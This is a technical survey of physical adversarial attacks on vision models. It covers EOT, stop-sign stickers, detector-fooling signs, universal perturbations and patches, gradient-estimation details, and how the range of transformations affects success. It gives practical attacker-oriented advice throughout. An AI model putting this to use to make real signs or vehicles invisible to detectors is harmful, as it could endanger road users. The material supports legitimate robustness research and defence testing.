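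The classifier labelled a real stop sign with black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of frames from a video shot in a moving car. In the 2017 version, the laboratory test of these stickers used 15 photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier labelled an ordinary stop sign correctly from all of these positions. Stickers spelling "LOVE HATE" produced the target class in 10 of the 15, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer.

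The classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers. It sorted 32 by 32 pixel images into 17 kinds of sign, with 91% accuracy on its test set.

### Did the signs fool a detector?

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues had argued that adversarial signs pose little threat to moving cars. They responded in October by running two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on RP2's published pictures and videos. They found that both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, whether the alteration was a poster or stickers. They gave no detection rates, and wrote that the effects were so strong that significance tests would be pointless.

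Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. If someone crops each picture tightly around the sign and resizes it to a standard size, the sign fills the frame from any distance, and much of the slant disappears too. A detector has to find the sign by itself, and the boxes it draws are rarely accurate, so the pattern appears at a slightly different position and size each time. They added that the classifier's images were very small, which gave an attacker fewer pixels to change.

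They also had a theoretical reason for doubt. If a pattern works while the distance and two viewing angles each vary over a range, there must be a three-dimensional family of images that the network gets wrong in the same way. They saw no evidence that networks' errors have this structure, and thought it simpler to suppose that the cropping had removed most of the variation.

The final RP2 paper partly confirms this. Eykholt and colleagues had controlled the crops by hand so that the test images would match the ones used in the optimization. The stickers worked less often when they instead cropped pseudo-randomly, keeping most of the sign in the picture, but the targeted success rate was still 70% on the original classifier and 60% on another sign classifier.

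Lu and colleagues' experiment could not separate the effect of cropping from the effect of switching networks. RP2 had optimized the signs against a small classifier, not against YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so the signs might have failed on these detectors even with perfect crops. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, and called finding such patterns, or disproving their existence, an important technical challenge.

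### ShapeShifter's answer

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, took up the challenge by applying EOT to Faster R-CNN directly. This detector first proposes many overlapping regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one. An attacker has to fool the classifier in all the regions that cover the sign. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged over regions as well as over backgrounds and transformations:

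$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T}\left[\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(M_t(x, s), y')\right] + c \,\|s - s_0\|_2^2 .$$

The operator $M_t(x, s)$ shifts, rotates and rescales the altered sign $s$ and pastes it onto a background photograph $x$. $L_i$ is the loss for the target class $y'$ in the $i$-th of $m$ regions, and $s_0$ is the original sign. The detector discards redundant regions in a step that has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues ran that step normally, then treated the regions it kept as fixed while they computed the gradient for the rest of the network.

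They chose a low value of $c$ to allow large changes, so their perturbations were conspicuous. They let the optimizer change only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters. They tested three printed signs from the same 15 distances and angles as RP2, then drove towards each one with a real stop sign next to it as a control.

| Sign | Indoor: target class | Indoor: no stop sign reported as top class | Video frames | Frames with target class | Frames with no detection | Frames with stop sign |
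|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "person" | 87% | 93% | 405 | 190 | 214 | 1 |
| Target "sports ball" | 40% | 93% | 445 | 161 | 284 | 0 |
| Untargeted | – | 73% | 367 | – | 361 | 0 |

(In the remaining six frames of the last video, the detector labelled the untargeted sign a bird.)

The detector recognized the real stop sign in every frame, so poor video cannot explain these failures. This settles the question that Lu and colleagues had left open by showing that an attacker with white-box access could make a physical sign that fooled a standard detector of the time in uncropped frames over a long approach. The attack was much better at hiding the stop sign than at producing the target class, which appeared in fewer than half of the frames.

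All three signs failed at 60 degrees, the steepest angle, which Chen and colleagues attribute to leaving the distortion from viewing angle out of the optimization. Their less conspicuous signs did much worse, with indoor targeted success rates of 13% for "person" and 27% for "sports ball".

They also ran the indoor photographs through seven other detectors, six of which found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted sign. If Lu and colleagues had tested that sign on one of those six, they would have seen the same failure as with RP2, even though the sign worked against the detector it was made for. The "person" sign transferred better to some networks, one of which found a stop sign in only one of 15 photographs.

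### Five fixed zoom levels against random ones

ShapeShifter drew its transformations at random. An apparently simpler alternative is a fixed grid of synthetic views, which needs neither a camera nor a random number generator and gives the optimizer the same objective at every step. Athalye and Sutskever compared random sampling with a fixed grid in their July 2017 paper.

They took one picture of a tabby cat and tried to make Inception v3 classify it as an oil filter at every zoom level from 1x to 5x. They used a budget of 0.05, presumably on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and made three versions of the picture:

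- Ordinary PGD, with no zooming during the optimization, gave a picture that fooled the classifier only at 1x.
- PGD against an ensemble of five classifiers, which enlarged the picture by 1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x before classifying it, gave a picture that worked at those five scales but failed at others in between.
- EOT, with zoom levels drawn uniformly from the whole range, gave a picture that worked throughout.

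The ensemble result is the most informative because nothing in the objective prevented the optimizer from finding a pattern that worked only at the five scales it was given. The objective has no term for 1.5x, and on an image 299 pixels wide, the edges at 1.5x are about 75 pixels from where they are at either 1x or 2x.

A finer grid would help, but it might have to be very fine. Athalye's ordinary adversarial cat stopped working when he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002. If each grid point protected against only that much zoom in either direction, covering 1x to 5x would take about 400 zoom levels. The number needed in practice is probably far lower, since optimizing over several scales should favour coarser patterns that tolerate more zoom. But each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations. Five values each for scale, rotation, brightness and the two directions of translation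 make 3,125. With random sampling, the attacker can add a parameter without evaluating more views at each step.

Athalye and Sutskever used one image and one target class, and plotted the comparison without giving success rates over repeated runs. The comparison clearly shows that a sparse grid can fail, but not how dense a grid needs to be. A few values might well be enough for brightness, since changing it leaves the pattern in place.

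### One perturbation for many images

Photographs of a single sign or face are a narrow case of a more general problem, which is to find one perturbation that works on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a small pattern $v$ that changes the classifier's label on most natural images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P_{x \sim \mu}\left(\hat{k}(x + v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right) \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

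where $\mu$ is the distribution of images, $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label, $\xi$ is the budget, and $\delta$ is here the share of failures they accept. Their algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images. Whenever $v$ does not yet fool the classifier on an image, it finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to $v$, and shrinks the result back to the budget if necessary. It repeats this until $v$ works on enough of the set.

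Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured overfitting to a set of photographs. With 10,000 images, the perturbation changed the labels of unseen images nearly as often as those of the images used to compute it. The gap was at most 2.4 percentage points across six networks and two ways of measuring the budget. For GoogLeNet, one of these networks, a perturbation computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of 78.9% of unseen images, while one computed from only 500 changed somewhat over 30%. They stress that the second figure is high for a classifier with 1,000 classes, but it also shows that a set of photographs can be much too small. The 34 pictures used for RP2 had far less variation to cover, since they all showed road signs.

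Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch, which they describe as a variant of EOT, is optimized over both many images and many transformations. EOT as first published used many transformations of one image, while universal perturbations used many images without transformations. Brown and colleagues note that Sharif and colleagues' frames were made for one person's face, whereas the patch is meant for any scene. This generality requires a large perturbation. They contrast the patch with a one-pixel attack that fooled a classifier on most of a set of tiny images but had to find a new pixel for each image. They also advise anyone who prints the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

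*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reviews later patch methods with added goals. Some generate realistic-looking patches, and others use the model's gradients or attention to choose the patch's location, whereas Brown and colleagues averaged over random locations.

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) tested whether a universal perturbation still works when it moves relative to the image, as a transparent sticker on a camera lens might. Xu and Singh applied 738 random transformations to each perturbation and counted the share after which it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of test images. With rotations of up to 20 degrees, the share was 0% for the standard universal perturbation and 69.9% for one made by plain gradient descent on random samples of both images and rotations. Their own algorithm, RobustUAP, reached 93.2%. It draws many more transformations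 at each step and keeps updating the perturbation on a batch of images until the perturbation's estimated robustness passes a threshold. Averaging over thousands of images therefore gave no protection against rotation, so using a large set of photographs does not remove the need to move the perturbation during optimization.

Random sampling can also overfit, but to the chosen distribution rather than to particular views. A perturbation that Xu and Singh optimized for simulated fog scored 95.2% on fog, 69.5% on snow, 3.9% under JPEG compression, and 0.1% under a mixture of small geometric and brightness changes.

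### Which parts of EOT were new

The methods differ mainly in what they average over:

| Method | Images | Changes to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | Photographs of one face | Random shifts up to 3 pixels, rotations up to 4° |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2016 | Up to 10,000 varied photographs | None |
| Athalye and Sutskever, July 2017 | One | Random scale, rotation, translation, noise and brightness |
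| Evtimov and colleagues, 2017 | 34 photographs of signs | None |
| The same group's final RP2, 2018 | Photographs and synthetic variants | Aligned with the sign in each picture |
| Brown and colleagues, December 2017 | Varied photographs | Random scale, rotation and location |
| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | Varied backgrounds | Random scale, rotation and translation |
| Xu and Singh, 2022 | 2,000 varied photographs | Random, from any chosen set |

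Two groups had published attacks in 2016 that optimized one perturbation over many inputs, and Sharif and colleagues had also moved their frames at random during the optimization. Athalye and Sutskever's July 2017 paper cites neither group. It contributed the general formulation, in which the attacker chooses any distribution of transformations and maximizes the average over it. It also showed that random sampling could cover a wide continuous range, which five fixed views could not. Later versions, written with Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, added the 3D rendering and the limit on the average visible change.

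RP2 was developed independently and uses a similar average. It began with photographs, and its final version added synthetic transformations. EOT can also use photographs. Chen and colleagues used real pictures as backgrounds and applied random transformations to the sign, so they had real scenery without having to photograph the sign from every position.

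## Estimating the gradient from random samples

EOT estimates its gradient from only a few transformations sampled at each step, so the estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one step. The size of the error depends on how many transformations the attacker samples and how they sample them.

### Moving the gradient inside the average

The method relies on this identity, in which every gradient is with respect to $\hat{x}$:

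$$\nabla \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(\hat{x}))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla \log P(\hat{y} \mid t(\hat{x}))\right].$$

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use this identity to attack classifiers that transform their input at random. If $T$ contains finitely many transformations, the identity follows from the rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For a continuous range of transformations, the average is an integral, and swapping the derivative and the integral requires some conditions, which Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) review in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*.

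The gradient estimate requires that $T$ not depend on $\hat{x}$. In Lee and colleagues' robot attack, $T$ does depend on $\hat{x}$ because the texture influences which views are sampled. An attacker who holds those views fixed while differentiating omits this influence from the gradient.

Second, the log-probability must not jump as $\hat{x}$ changes. Suppose a camera adds random noise $u$, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, to a pixel value $x$ and then rounds to a whole number. The average output is exactly $x$, so its slope is 1. But each individual output is flat except where it jumps, so every sampled gradient is 0, and averaging a million of them still gives 0. (Most networks have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly but the output doesn't jump. These are harmless, since a random transformation almost never lands exactly on one.)

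When the exchange holds, the attacker draws $N$ independent transformations and computes

$$g_N = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log P(\hat{y} \mid t_i(\hat{x})).$$

Each term equals the true gradient $G$ on average, so $g_N$ is an unbiased estimate of $G$, even for $N = 1$. Let $V$ be the expected squared distance between one sampled gradient and $G$, which is the gradient's variance summed over all pixels. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance $NV$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, which leaves $V/N$. The typical error is the square root of this, $\sqrt{V/N}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

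The number of pixels doesn't enter this formula directly. If no sampled gradient is longer than $L$, then $V$ is at most $L^2$, however many pixels the image has. Mohamed and colleagues give a bound of this kind and note that machine learning practitioners often manage with a single sample per step.

### A worked example

What matters to an attacker is how large $V$ is compared with $|G|^2$, the squared length of the true gradient. Suppose $V = 9|G|^2$. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The expected squared length of the estimate is then $|G|^2 + 9|G|^2/N$, of which only the first part comes from the true gradient. If the noise spreads over many pixels, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and $G$ is about

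$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/N}} .$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

| Samples per step | Alignment with the true gradient | Progress per step, relative to an exact gradient | The same, divided by the number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 31% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 53% | 5.3% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 82% | 2.0% |

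The last two columns use a simplified form of the model in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). It assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction and that the attacker picks the best step size for each $N$. In this model, a step makes half as much progress as one using the exact gradient when $N$ equals the noise scale, which is 9 samples here. Beyond that, extra samples add less and less progress.

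An attacker can estimate the ratio for their own problem. The average dot product of gradients from two independent transformations is $|G|^2$, and the average squared length of one gradient is $|G|^2 + V$. A few dozen sampled gradients are enough to estimate both averages roughly. In the example, the cosine between gradients from two random views would be only about 0.1.

### Many cheap steps or a few accurate ones

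If only the number of passes through the network matters, the table supports taking many steps with one sample each. While the gradient barely changes, forty one-sample steps, each a fortieth the size, add up to a single forty-sample step. When the gradient does change, the small steps are better because each one recomputes it. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* that extra EOT samples improve the gradient estimate at the current point but give no information about the gradient nearby.

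But one-sample steps have to be small, or the noise makes the perturbation change erratically. They also have to run one after another, while a graphics processor can often handle ten or forty transformed images together in little more time than one. The example's ratio of 9 won't stay constant either. Near an optimum, $G$ shrinks towards zero but $V$ does not, because the gradients for different views still point in different directions. It therefore makes sense to begin with few samples and use more, or take smaller steps, towards the end.

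In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) varied the number of samples per step and the number of steps while attacking a classifier with random input transformations. One version of their attack averaged the logits, the scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. In this version, going from 10 to 20 samples lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and going from 200 to 800 steps lowered it by about 8, so each doubling of the computation lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both cases. With the ordinary EOT loss, the extra steps lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and the extra samples didn't lower it at all.

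### Sample sizes in practice

For their simulated objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over batches of 40 poses. Rendering a new pose took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, with at least 8 new poses.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, used $N = 4$ to attack traffic-sign classifiers with a ring-shaped patch that follows the edge of the sign and leaves the numbers and symbols uncovered. A segmentation model finds the sign's outline, and a second network generates the patch. The generator learns to lower the logit of the true class, averaged over four random combinations of rotation (up to 15° either way), scale (0.9 to 1.1), brightness (0.8 to 1.2) and contrast (0.9 to 1.1). Ji and colleagues report success rates of up to 90%. They write that a larger $N$ would make the patch more robust but would require proportionally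 more computation. The transformation ranges are fairly narrow, so the gradients from different samples should agree better than they would over all the poses of a 3D object.

Eight samples per step is also common, as in *AdvScene* (2026). *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models that averages gradients over eight draws before each update. Each draw places the patch at one random location in a batch of four images. An update averages over 32 patched images but only eight locations, so the noise from the choice of location falls as if $N$ were 8. A published sample size is hard to interpret without knowing which random quantities the samples share.

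### Fresh, reused and stratified samples

Drawing fresh samples at every step keeps the gradient estimate unbiased and prevents the optimizer from tailoring the perturbation to particular views, as it did with the five fixed zoom levels.

Reusing samples saves rendering time. But the perturbation has already adapted to the reused samples, so their gradients give a biased estimate, and their errors persist from one step to the next instead of cancelling. With 8 new poses per step, 100 steps of Athalye and colleagues' procedure would use 832 different poses, compared with 4,000 if every pose were new. Reuse is reasonable when rendering takes much longer than a pass through the network. There is little reason to reuse samples for flat images, where a random rotation takes almost no time.

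Stratified sampling spreads the draws evenly across a parameter's range. With ten independent rotations per step, any given tenth of the range gets no sample in about 35% of steps. The attacker can instead divide the range into ten equal intervals and draw one angle at random from each. If all angles are equally likely, the estimate remains unbiased, and its variance is never higher than with independent draws. Stratifying helps most when the gradient depends strongly on the stratified parameter. Stratifying every parameter at once would need as many combinations as a fixed grid, so stratifying one or two is more practical.

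Momentum reuses old gradients instead of old samples. The attacker keeps a running average,

$$m_k = \mu \, m_{k-1} + (1 - \mu) \, g_k ,$$

and moves along $m_k$. With $\mu = 0.9$, the running average has one nineteenth of the variance of a single step's estimate. In the worked example, this would raise the alignment of one-sample steps from 0.32 to 0.82 without any extra passes through the network. That assumes the true gradient hardly changes over the last ten or twenty steps. If it changes faster, the old gradients are out of date. Sitawarin and colleagues found momentum important to the success of their attack but very sensitive to $\mu$, and switched to an optimizer that combines several values.

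### Taking the sign of a noisy gradient

PGD's usual sign step is biased even when the gradient estimate is not, because the average of the signs of several estimates can differ from the sign of their average.

*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) contains an example in which the sign is wrong 90% of the time. In a version for one pixel, the gradient might be −1 in nine views out of ten and +19 in the tenth, perhaps because of strong glare. The true gradient is the mean, +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value. But the sign of a single sample is negative with probability 0.9, so one-sample sign steps will tend to lower it. If the attacker averages ten samples before taking the sign, the average is positive whenever at least one of them is a glare view, which happens in about 65% of steps. Averaging the signs of ten samples would not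 help, since most of the signs are wrong.

This is a lopsided case. The same paper shows that when the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the sign is wrong at most half the time, so sign steps still help on average. But they lose the size of the gradient, and *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) gives simple functions on which sign steps never converge to the optimum. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a more favourable result, under noise with occasional extreme values, for an optimizer that takes the sign of a momentum average.

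Sign steps suit a budget that limits each pixel separately, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that they made attacks much stronger. The theory suggests averaging the sampled gradients before taking the sign, and being suspicious of sign steps with $N = 1$. The table assumes ordinary gradient steps, so the best sample size for sign steps may differ. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) develops separate noise scales for sign-based methods.

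### Rounding and compression

Cameras round pixel values to whole numbers, and JPEG compression rounds the coefficients that describe each small block of the image. Both have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who differentiates through them exactly gets no gradient at all. There are several substitutes:

- Apply the real rounding to the image, but compute the gradient as if rounding did nothing. The camera-noise example gives some justification, since the average rounded value there had a slope of 1.
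- Replace rounding with a smooth approximation. Sitawarin and colleagues used $[x] + (x - [x])^3$, where $[x]$ is the nearest whole number. Its slope is 0 at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them.
- Train a small network to imitate the transformation and differentiate through that network.

The third option can fail badly. Sitawarin and colleagues compared substitutes on transformations whose exact gradients they could also compute. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 26% with exact gradients, to 41% when they treated each transformation as if it did nothing, and only to 65% when they used trained imitations for most of the transformations. One likely reason is that each output pixel of the imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels across the image.

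All of these substitutes bias the gradient, and more samples will not remove that bias. The attacker should therefore always measure success with the real transformation.

### What software libraries average

Many people run EOT through a library. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used one, ART, which began at IBM. Its EOT wrapper averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations. Any attack in the library can then use the wrapped classifier like an ordinary one.

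The mean of the loss gradients is the gradient of EOT's objective, the mean log-probability. The mean prediction can rank perturbations differently from this objective. Suppose one perturbation gives the target class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.3 in two views, and another gives it 0.6 in both. The first has the higher mean probability (0.645 against 0.6) but the lower mean log-probability (−0.61 against −0.51). The mean prediction can also be high when the attack fails in some views, so it can't replace adversariality, which counts each view separately.

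A notebook for a later version of ART repeats Athalye's guacamole demonstration on a picture of a tractor. EOT uses ten random rotations of up to 22.5° for each gradient. The ordinary attack has the same budget (8 on the 0–255 scale) and number of steps (30) as EOT, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in Athalye's guide, although EOT still uses ten times as many passes through the network. The ordinary attack failed when the picture was rotated by 22.5°, while the EOT picture remained "guacamole" at all five angles tested. The final check uses the classifier without the EOT step, which would have added a second random rotation to each test image.

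### Signs of a poor estimate

The clearest warning sign is a perturbation that succeeds on the transformations used to optimize it but fails on fresh ones. This can happen even when no samples are reused, if the attacker stops at the first good result. Suppose a perturbation works on 70% of transformations, and the attacker checks it on ten new draws after every step, stopping when all ten succeed. Each check has a 2.8% chance of passing by luck, so over 100 checks the chance of at least one false pass is about 94%. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attacks on randomized classifiers typically use 10 to 30 samples, and recommends confirming success with many more. About 150 gave stable results for the defence in that paper.

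Another warning sign is a result that changes with the random seed. Some variation is normal, because different runs can end at different local optima. Raising $N$ helps to distinguish this from gradient noise, which was probably responsible if the runs then agree. If they still disagree, the attacker should run several seeds and report the spread.

If results keep improving as $N$ rises, the original $N$ was too small for the number of steps. In *DRIFT* (2025), which tests a randomized defence, going from 5 to 20 samples per step lowered the defended model's accuracy by about 19 percentage points at the larger budgets. At a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, about 6 of those points came from the last doubling, from 10 to 20. Accuracy was still falling, so the accuracy measured with 20 samples may overstate the model's robustness. Doubling $N$ at a fixed number of steps also doubles the passes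 through the network, so a tester should also run the smaller $N$ for twice as many steps to check whether better gradients caused the improvement.

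## Choosing the transformations and how widely they vary

An attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be has a reason to include every plausible view in the distribution, but a wider distribution requires a larger perturbation. In an example from Athalye and colleagues, withstanding rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than withstanding rotation, translation and rescaling together. Some distributions make the attack impossible. If a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1, none of the original picture reaches the model, so no perturbation can have any effect. Extreme noise, heavy blur and great distance come close to this case.

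They did not measure how quickly the price rises.

### A linear model of the cost

This simple model is only an illustration of where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the distribution contains $n$ equally likely transformations, and the objective changes linearly with the perturbation $\delta$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for transformation $i$ with respect to the source image. Every $g_i$ has length 1, and the cosine between any two of them is $r$. The budget fixes the Euclidean length of $\delta$ at $\varepsilon$.

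An attacker who cares about one view only sets $\delta = \varepsilon g_i$ and gains $\varepsilon$ in that view. EOT points $\delta$ along the mean gradient $\bar{g}$ and gains $\varepsilon|\bar{g}|$ on average. The squared length of the sum of the gradients has $n$ terms equal to 1 and $n(n-1)$ terms equal to $r$, so

$$|\bar{g}| = \sqrt{\frac{n + n(n-1)r}{n^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}} .$$

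This is the share of the single-view effect that the perturbation keeps, and by symmetry it is the same in every view.

| Number of transformations | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.25$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

With 16 unrelated views, the perturbation keeps a quarter of its effect, so it would have to be four times as large to compensate. If the views have anything in common, it keeps at least $\sqrt{r}$ of its effect, however many views there are. The loss depends mainly on how much the views disagree and much less on their number. Adding more angles within a 5° range weakens the perturbation almost not at all, while extending the range to 90° adds views whose gradients are mostly unrelated to the existing ones.

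In the model, a perturbation optimized for one view has its full effect of 1 in that view and a fraction $r$ of that effect in every other view. With $n = 16$ views and $r = 0.25$, its average effect is 0.30. EOT raises the average to 0.55 but lowers the peak from 1 to 0.55.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how large an effect is needed to change the model's answer. If half of the full single-view effect is enough, the EOT perturbation succeeds in all 16 views and the single-view perturbation succeeds in one. If 60% is needed, the EOT perturbation fails in every view, while the single-view perturbation still works in its own. A wide distribution therefore helps an attacker with perturbation budget to spare, but it can make the attack fail in every view if the attacker is already near the limit.

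Real gradients are less regular, because neighbouring views agree more than distant ones and networks aren't linear. An attacker can still estimate an average $r$ by averaging the cosine between gradients from random pairs of views. In the earlier worked example on sample sizes, $r$ was 0.1, which would leave a perturbation with about a third of its single-view effect over a large number of views.

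Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, describe the same problem in textures that hide cars from detectors. Gradients from similar viewpoints largely repeat each other, and gradients from very different viewpoints can cancel. They go through the gradients of a batch in turn and subtract from each one its components along the earlier gradients. This stops a cluster of similar views from dominating the update, though the result is no longer the gradient of EOT's plain average. They also found that when the camera is far away, the car covers so few pixels that most texture points get no gradient, so they copy one from the nearest point that has it. With both changes, their attack success rate was on average 13.46% higher across distances and 11.03% higher across angles than that of the best earlier methods. Because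 those comparisons are with other attacks, they don't show how much of the gain came from reducing the conflict between views.

### Rotation, scale and location

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of transformation range most directly, in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*. They attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 with patches for 100 randomly chosen target classes. In each experiment, they restricted the range of one kind of transformation during optimization, then tested each patch on 512 images over the full range.

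Fendley and colleagues widened the allowed range of rotation in steps of 36°. Wider ranges lowered the peak success rate but raised the average, as in the linear model. They suggest that different regions of the patch compete at particular angles, and that a wide range produces a compromise that is less effective at any one angle.

Scale mattered most of the three. Success dropped steeply once the patch was smaller than about 30% of the image's edge. Patches optimized at large sizes also transferred to small sizes better than small-size patches transferred to large ones. Fendley and colleagues think this is because each pixel matters less in a large patch, which favours patterns that survive shrinking. A small patch also covers less of the picture, so success would still drop somewhat even if the patch were optimized for exactly the sizes at which it is used.

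For location, they compared patches optimized at the most salient spot in each image (where pixels have most influence on the true class), at the least salient spot, and at random spots. These are the mean success rates for the 15 target classes in the middle of their ranking:

| Optimized at | Tested at most salient spot | Tested at random spots | Tested at least salient spot |
|---|---|---|---|
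| Most salient spot | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random spots | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least salient spot | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Fendley and colleagues conclude that random placement is good enough, which the first two rows support but the last column does not. At the least salient spot, the specialized patch beat the random-placement patch by 12 percentage points overall and by 26 points for the 15 least effective target classes (49.7% against 23.8%). An attacker who knows that the patch will end up in an unimportant part of the picture would do better to optimize it for that spot.

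Three of the same researchers extended the work to three dimensions. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, simulated a flat patch in front of a camera and varied its roll (turning in its own plane, like a steering wheel), its yaw (turning sideways, like a door) and its distance. They picked 15 target classes in three groups of five, according to how well each class had worked in early trials. Their score is the mean attack success over transformations, or mAST:

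$$\mathrm{mAST} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \frac{1}{\beta - \alpha} \int_{\alpha}^{\beta} S_c(\phi)\, d\phi ,$$

where $C$ is the set of target classes and $S_c(\phi)$ is the success rate for class $c$ when the tested parameter has the value $\phi$. In other words, it is adversariality under a uniform distribution over the whole test range from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, averaged over classes.

| Parameter | Range during optimization | Five best classes | Five middle classes | Five worst classes |
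|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll | ±45° | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Roll | ±90° | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Roll | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Yaw | 0° | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | ±20° | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Yaw | ±40° | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Yaw | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Distance | 7 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 6 to 8 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Distance | 5 to 9 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
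| Distance | 4 to 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Lennon and colleagues tested patches at all 360 degrees of roll, so a patch that always worked inside its optimized range and never outside it would score 0.25 for ±45°, 0.5 for ±90° and 1 for ±180°. The best target classes scored 0.49, 0.65 and 0.81. Patches optimized for the two narrower ranges therefore also worked at some angles outside them, while those optimized for ±180° did not always work. For mid-scoring classes, widening the range from ±90° to ±180° brought no improvement, and the worst classes barely worked at any width. This fits the threshold in the linear model, since the compromise works only when the target class has some margin.

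Middle-group patches optimized without any roll succeeded nearly 100% of the time when upright but failed as soon as they turned, a difference that the averages hide. Those optimized for all angles succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time at every angle, so they are the worse choice when a sign is certain to hang straight.

Lennon and colleagues found that wider ranges generally help, and they present this as a contrast with the 2020 paper. I think the difference is mostly one of emphasis.

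 The averages rose in both studies and the peaks fell in both, but mAST records only the average.

Patches optimized at a single angle tolerated more yaw than roll. They scored 0.34 on yaw over a test range of 180°, equivalent to full success across about 61°, and 0.08 on roll over 360°, equivalent to about 29°. The likely reason is that a 20° yaw narrows a flat patch by only 6%, while a 20° roll moves the pixels at its edge by about a third of their distance from the centre. It therefore makes more sense to judge the width of a rotation range by how far the pattern moves than by the number of degrees.

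Patches also fail at large yaw angles, whatever distribution they are optimized over. At 60°, the patch appears half as wide as it does head-on. Success fell steeply around that angle and was close to zero by 70° in almost every case. Widening the yaw range used in optimization from ±40° to ±60° changed the scores by only 0.04, 0.02 and −0.02.

When Lennon and colleagues varied roll and yaw together, each had about the same effect as it had alone, which suggests that an attacker can choose these two ranges separately. They did not vary the lighting. They gave every patch the same 200 optimization steps. A wide range makes the gradient noisier, so longer runs might have reduced the disadvantage of wide ranges.

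### Measuring where a patch works in a real scene

In *AdvScene*, Xiaoyong Yuan and Lan Zhang tested the range of transformations in digital reconstructions of real places. They used Gaussian splatting, which builds a 3D model of a scene out of small translucent blobs, from photographs taken at many positions. They optimized a flat patch on one photograph, the anchor view, attached it to the object's surface in the model, and rendered the scene from new positions.

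Their measure is the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which the attack succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}.$$

A condition $\theta$ has nine components: the camera's yaw, pitch and roll, its azimuth, elevation and distance relative to the object, and the image's zoom, horizontal shift and vertical shift. $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. Yuan and Zhang rendered 91 values of each component with three noise variants, for 2,457 views per scene. Since 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457, they apparently changed one component at a time, so the envelope covers nine lines through the anchor view and few combinations of changes, such as a view that is both far away and from the side.

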